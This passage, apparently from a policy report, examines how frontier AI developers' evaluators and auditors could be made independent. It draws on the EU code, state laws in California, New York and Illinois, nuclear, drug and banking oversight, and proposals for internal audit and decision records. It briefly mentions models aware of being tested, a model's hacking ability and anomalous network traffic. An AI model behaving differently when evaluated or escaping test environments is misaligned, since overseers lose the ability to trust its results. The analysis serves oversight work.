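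### What a developer tells the AI Office

The code is much more specific about documentation than about placement. Before selling a model in Europe, a signatory writes a Model Report and gives the EU's AI Office a copy, redacted only where national security law requires. The signatory can have up to 15 more business days if the office thinks it is acting in good faith and it sends the main justification straight away. Later versions need a changelog explaining what changed and why.

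In the report, the company has to justify why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the conditions in which that justification would fail. It also explains how it decided to proceed and whether outside advice affected the decision. For questions about placement, the most useful entry may be the description of the access and resources the company gave its internal evaluation teams. A regulator who reads that two engineers spent nine days on a test can take that into account when judging the result, even if the same person managed the evaluators and the launch.

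The company must include at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the company to pick the most flattering examples. METR and Redwood lacked this protection on their first visits to OpenAI, when they worked from transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching.

However, the company decides which evaluations are relevant, and this part of the code does not require a list of tests that staff planned and then cancelled. Someone could still drop an unwelcome test before the report is written.

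Signatories also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, except in some cases, which they must justify. They attach any available reports from these evaluators. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings as far as existing confidentiality duties allow, so the confidentiality terms in an evaluator's contract could remove much of that control.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, duties to register and to protect whistleblowers also begin on 1 January 2027, while duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine,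 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The California and Illinois laws both require a developer to describe its "internal governance practices" in its published framework. A developer could satisfy that requirement with almost any structure. For example, it would probably comply if it put its evaluators under the head of sales, published this and followed the rest of its framework.

These laws do give documentation some legal weight. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model, and can use a system card to do so. Under the Illinois law, it can't make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, though it has a defence if a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An unexplained omission like the missing GPT-4.1 system card would be harder to defend under such a law if the model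 counted as a frontier model. That definition depends on computing power, so the company couldn't change the model's status by calling it something else.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The terms described here come from the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the signed act may differ in detail. Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor and provide access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including how it has designated and "empowered" the senior staff responsible for carrying them out. Under a strict reading of "empowered", an auditor could report that the head of evaluation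 has no budget of her own. The developer must publish the report with redactions within 30 days and keep the full version until five years after the model's deployment ends.

The auditor under Illinois SB 315 checks whether a developer followed the act and its own framework, so a company with a vague framework has an easier audit. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI weakened its framework when it dropped its commitment on fine-tuned testing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as part of a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works, which is therefore only partly right.

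The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the ordinary arrangement. The Illinois bill bars payment that depends on the result and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting firm could audit a developer that also buys its other services. The bill also lacks the random assignment and surprise re-checks that were probably important to the improvement in Gujarat. Penalties are modest, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The larger fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

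### Which staff the state laws protect

Illinois gives whistleblower protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most people who evaluate dangerous capabilities should qualify. Someone who writes system cards might not if their job is to describe other people's assessments, even though they may be the first to see a manager cut a finding. They would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

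Covered employees can report a serious danger or a breach of the act to state or federal officials, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. The provision doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it wouldn't protect a tester for taking her concerns to METR, as OpenAI's three dismissed researchers were accused of doing in some form.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process and send the person who reported a concern monthly updates. At least every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This gives evaluators a way to raise concerns above their own managers, wherever their team sits, which OpenAI's published framework didn't clearly provide. But a company may release a model every two months, so a quarterly report could reach directors after the release it concerns.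 The process also covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, not ordinary disputes about wording.

California has a similar process. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees there can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, while in Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the AI act. This difference matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco.

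### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Meta, signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The EU code, which Meta refused to sign, recommends these three elements among others. No court can enforce the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding".

The accord is one page long and leaves much for the companies to decide. A board committee could meet its terms even if it heard only from the chief executive and never questioned evaluators in private. Unlike the EU code, the accord does not separate the executive who runs research from the one who monitors its risks.

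### Nuclear inspectors and the construction schedule

The US Atomic Energy Commission adopted its quality assurance rules for nuclear plants in 1970. They are now Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the first criterion, on organisation, the people who verify safety-related work must have the authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and check that the solutions were carried out. They must also report to a high enough level of management to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

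The plant's owner can choose any organisational structure that achieves this, as long as the person responsible for quality assurance has direct access to the managers she needs. Another criterion bars auditors from auditing work for which they are directly responsible, and a third allows people to verify a colleague's design but not their own.

This rule is worth copying because it identifies the pressure that matters. An AI developer could apply it by asking whether the evaluators' manager would lose anything if the launch were delayed by a month. At OpenAI in May 2024, Mira Murati was due to present GPT-4o on a fixed date, so any evaluators reporting to her would have failed that test.

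The rule on independence didn't prevent serious failures at the nuclear plants it covered. In 1984, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told Congress that major construction problems at some of these plants came mainly from utility managers' failure to control their projects. The rule evidently couldn't make up for managers who didn't know how to build a reactor. The Zimmer plant in Ohio had so many quality problems that its owners converted it to burn coal when it was almost finished.

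### Drug makers' power to reject a batch

A US regulation, 21 CFR 211.22, requires drug factories to have a quality control unit. It doesn't specify whom the unit reports to, although it is often cited as a model of independence. Management can designate any person or part of the company as the unit. European manufacturing guidelines, by contrast, require the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other.

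The American regulation instead gives the unit the power to approve or reject every ingredient, package and finished batch. The unit can also review production records to check whether staff investigated errors. A batch can't leave the factory until the unit approves it, so a manager who wants to ship quickly has to persuade the unit, and the product waits if the unit hasn't decided. In most AI companies, a person who objects to a release has to persuade someone else to stop it.

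The unit also approves labels. Applied to AI, this would give the people who can reject a model control over its system card too, and the staff who built the model would do neither job. This would avoid a reassuring summary written by someone who never saw the failed tests, but nobody outside the unit would check whether it had described a test badly.

Drug makers work to agreed specifications for purity and strength, so rejecting a batch is fairly routine. An AI evaluator with the same power would often have to decide without a specification, and would be blocking a company's main product for the season instead of one batch among hundreds. She would therefore face much more pressure to approve.

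For years, one of the faults US drug inspectors cited most often was that a company had no written procedures for its quality unit or didn't follow them. Evidently, a company can have the required unit and still neglect the unit's duties.

### How banks check their models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised banks on checking the mathematical models they use for lending and trading. They wrote that people who validate a model should generally not be its developers or users, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They treated separate reporting lines as one way to support this independence, which they said should be "judged by actions and outcomes".

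The guidance also allowed developers to do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent party critically reviewed their work and did further checks. This arrangement suits AI well because the people who trained a model will often be best able to run the first tests.

According to the guidance, a useful challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. These correspond closely to how likely a team is to report a problem frankly, to find it and to get somebody to act on it. The supervisors evidently thought that a bank couldn't make up for a lack of one of the three with more of another.

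A validator can check a bank's model by comparing last year's predicted defaults with the loans that went bad, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe. Supervisors can revise guidance without a new law, as the OCC did in October 2025 when it told community banks that they didn't have to validate their models every year. The 2011 text is therefore more useful as a design than as a description of what banks must do today.

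### The case for internal auditors

Schuett proposes that AI developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board. The executive in charge of risk would tell the directors how dangerous a model is, and the head of audit would tell them how far to trust that assessment. Auditors could examine how evaluators chose their tests and attend the discussions where staff interpret the results. They could also use early results to predict later ones, which would help directors judge how well a test generalises.

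He adds that whistleblowers could go to auditors. OpenAI has dismissed staff for sending confidential information outside the company, and an employee who takes a confidential result to an auditor hasn't done that.

Schuett accepts that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping a head of audit inside the company and bringing in specialists for particular reviews. The head would know the organisation and could keep the most sensitive material within it, while the specialists would supply technical skill. The company could also recruit auditors from its own safety teams, but they would need a cooling-off period before auditing controls they had helped to design.

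The arrangement can change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo was outsourcing all its internal auditing in 2018, then shared the work with outside firms, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

The shortage of skills matters more for some questions than others. An auditor with little knowledge of AI can establish whether a planned test took place, which version of the model it used and whether anyone answered a written objection. She would have caught the mismatch in Meta's Llama 4 score. But she couldn't judge whether two weeks of trying to bring out a dangerous ability was a serious attempt, and release decisions often depend on that judgment.

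### How often, and how deeply?

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into those of the model, the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls), and governance (including the board and release decisions). Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because decision rights change more slowly than models. They can also be badly misleading. When hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company had documented risk registers and incident procedures but had left a known weakness unrepaired.

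Illinois's annual audit is mostly of this kind. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers make major releases about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover roughly three of them, usually after customers had started using the models. They suggest keeping annual audits for governance and using automated checks for systems that change constantly. For sudden problems, a company could commission a short review of six to eight weeks. Even that is much longer than OpenAI took to release Astra after first warning about its hacking ability.

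They also want auditors to disclose what they couldn't see. Professional standards distinguish "reasonable" assurance from weaker "limited" assurance. If a developer denies its auditors the logs and the code, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain why. Directors would then know that "we found no problems" was based on reading policies, not on examining the systems.

More reviewers can leave a board less well informed. A large developer may soon have to deal with the AI Office, an Illinois auditor, several embedded evaluators and its own audit team, all using different terms and thresholds. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue" and recommends that the reviewers coordinate their reports. But they are most useful to a board when they disagree, and a single agreed report could hide their disagreements.

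### What if the board does nothing?

An auditor who reports to the board depends on part-time directors whom the chief executive may have helped choose. Schuett discusses OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld information from them. Staff and the public objected, Altman returned, and most of those directors left. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell what an internal audit team would have changed.

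The directors had the formal authority to remove him, but their main difficulty was making the decision last. Better evidence might have helped them explain it. A board is more likely to succeed with a smaller step, such as delaying a release by two weeks, especially if it agreed beforehand what finding would trigger the delay. The directors would then be following a rule instead of publicly challenging the chief executive's judgement.

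External supervisors can hesitate too. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Credit Suisse, which collapsed in 2023 after its Swiss regulator had raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

Senior managers can also influence auditors informally. Schuett says independence is a continual problem for every internal audit team and recommends using outside auditors as well. An auditor who hopes to become a vice president has much the same conflict of interest as a World Bank evaluator who hopes for a job in operations.

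### A named owner for each decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues focus more on who can refuse than on where a checker is placed. Under their October 2026 proposal, a developer would write a record before each important decision. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Staff would later add what happened. The objector's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going ahead.

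The record would cover releases and earlier choices, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Such a record would have shown who, if anyone, decided that the odd network traffic at OpenAI in May 2026 could wait, and who decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra.

They also want an independent supervisor with the power to stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A pooled fund would pay the supervisor's team, so no developer would pay its own supervisors. The person with the authority to stop work wouldn't report to the chief executive, and the developer couldn't dismiss that person. These terms go well beyond METR's at Anthropic or Apollo's at OpenAI, and would meet all six matters of independence if a developer agreed to them.

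A developer has little reason to agree alone, because it could lose its lead if it accepted a stop and its rivals didn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask companies at first only to publish who holds each power. The stops would take effect once a set number of developers had signed. They conclude that lasting supervision needs a law, because a company could still withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere.

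A manager named as the owner of a decision may, if she expects blame, choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can lower his patients' death rate by refusing the sickest. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge whether the manager considered the evidence and answered objections, regardless of how the decision turned out. That is fairer, but it also rewards a manager who writes a polished reply to every warning and never changes her mind.

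The best protection they suggest against this is counting how many decisions changed after an objection, which is more informative than counting how many times someone stopped a model. If a developer recorded 60 objections in a year and none changed a decision, either the objections were poor or the process was for show. A company could still inflate the count by inviting trivial objections and accepting them, so someone independent would have to read a sample.

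They also propose publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A separate independent body, not the developer, would define in advance what counts as a completed review. The figures are meant to reveal "review debt", where a company starts on its next model before dealing with the findings about the last. METR's repeated objection about test awareness looks like an example. They don't treat the ratio of review time to build time as a measure of safety, because a long review can be a bad one.

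The evidence for all this is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to Toyota's rule that any worker can stop the production line, but they chose the examples themselves and didn't compare organisations with and without such rules. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. A developer could test the easiest part fairly quickly by keeping the records for a randomly chosen half of its internal evaluation decisions and checking whether objections came earlier or changed more decisions in that half.
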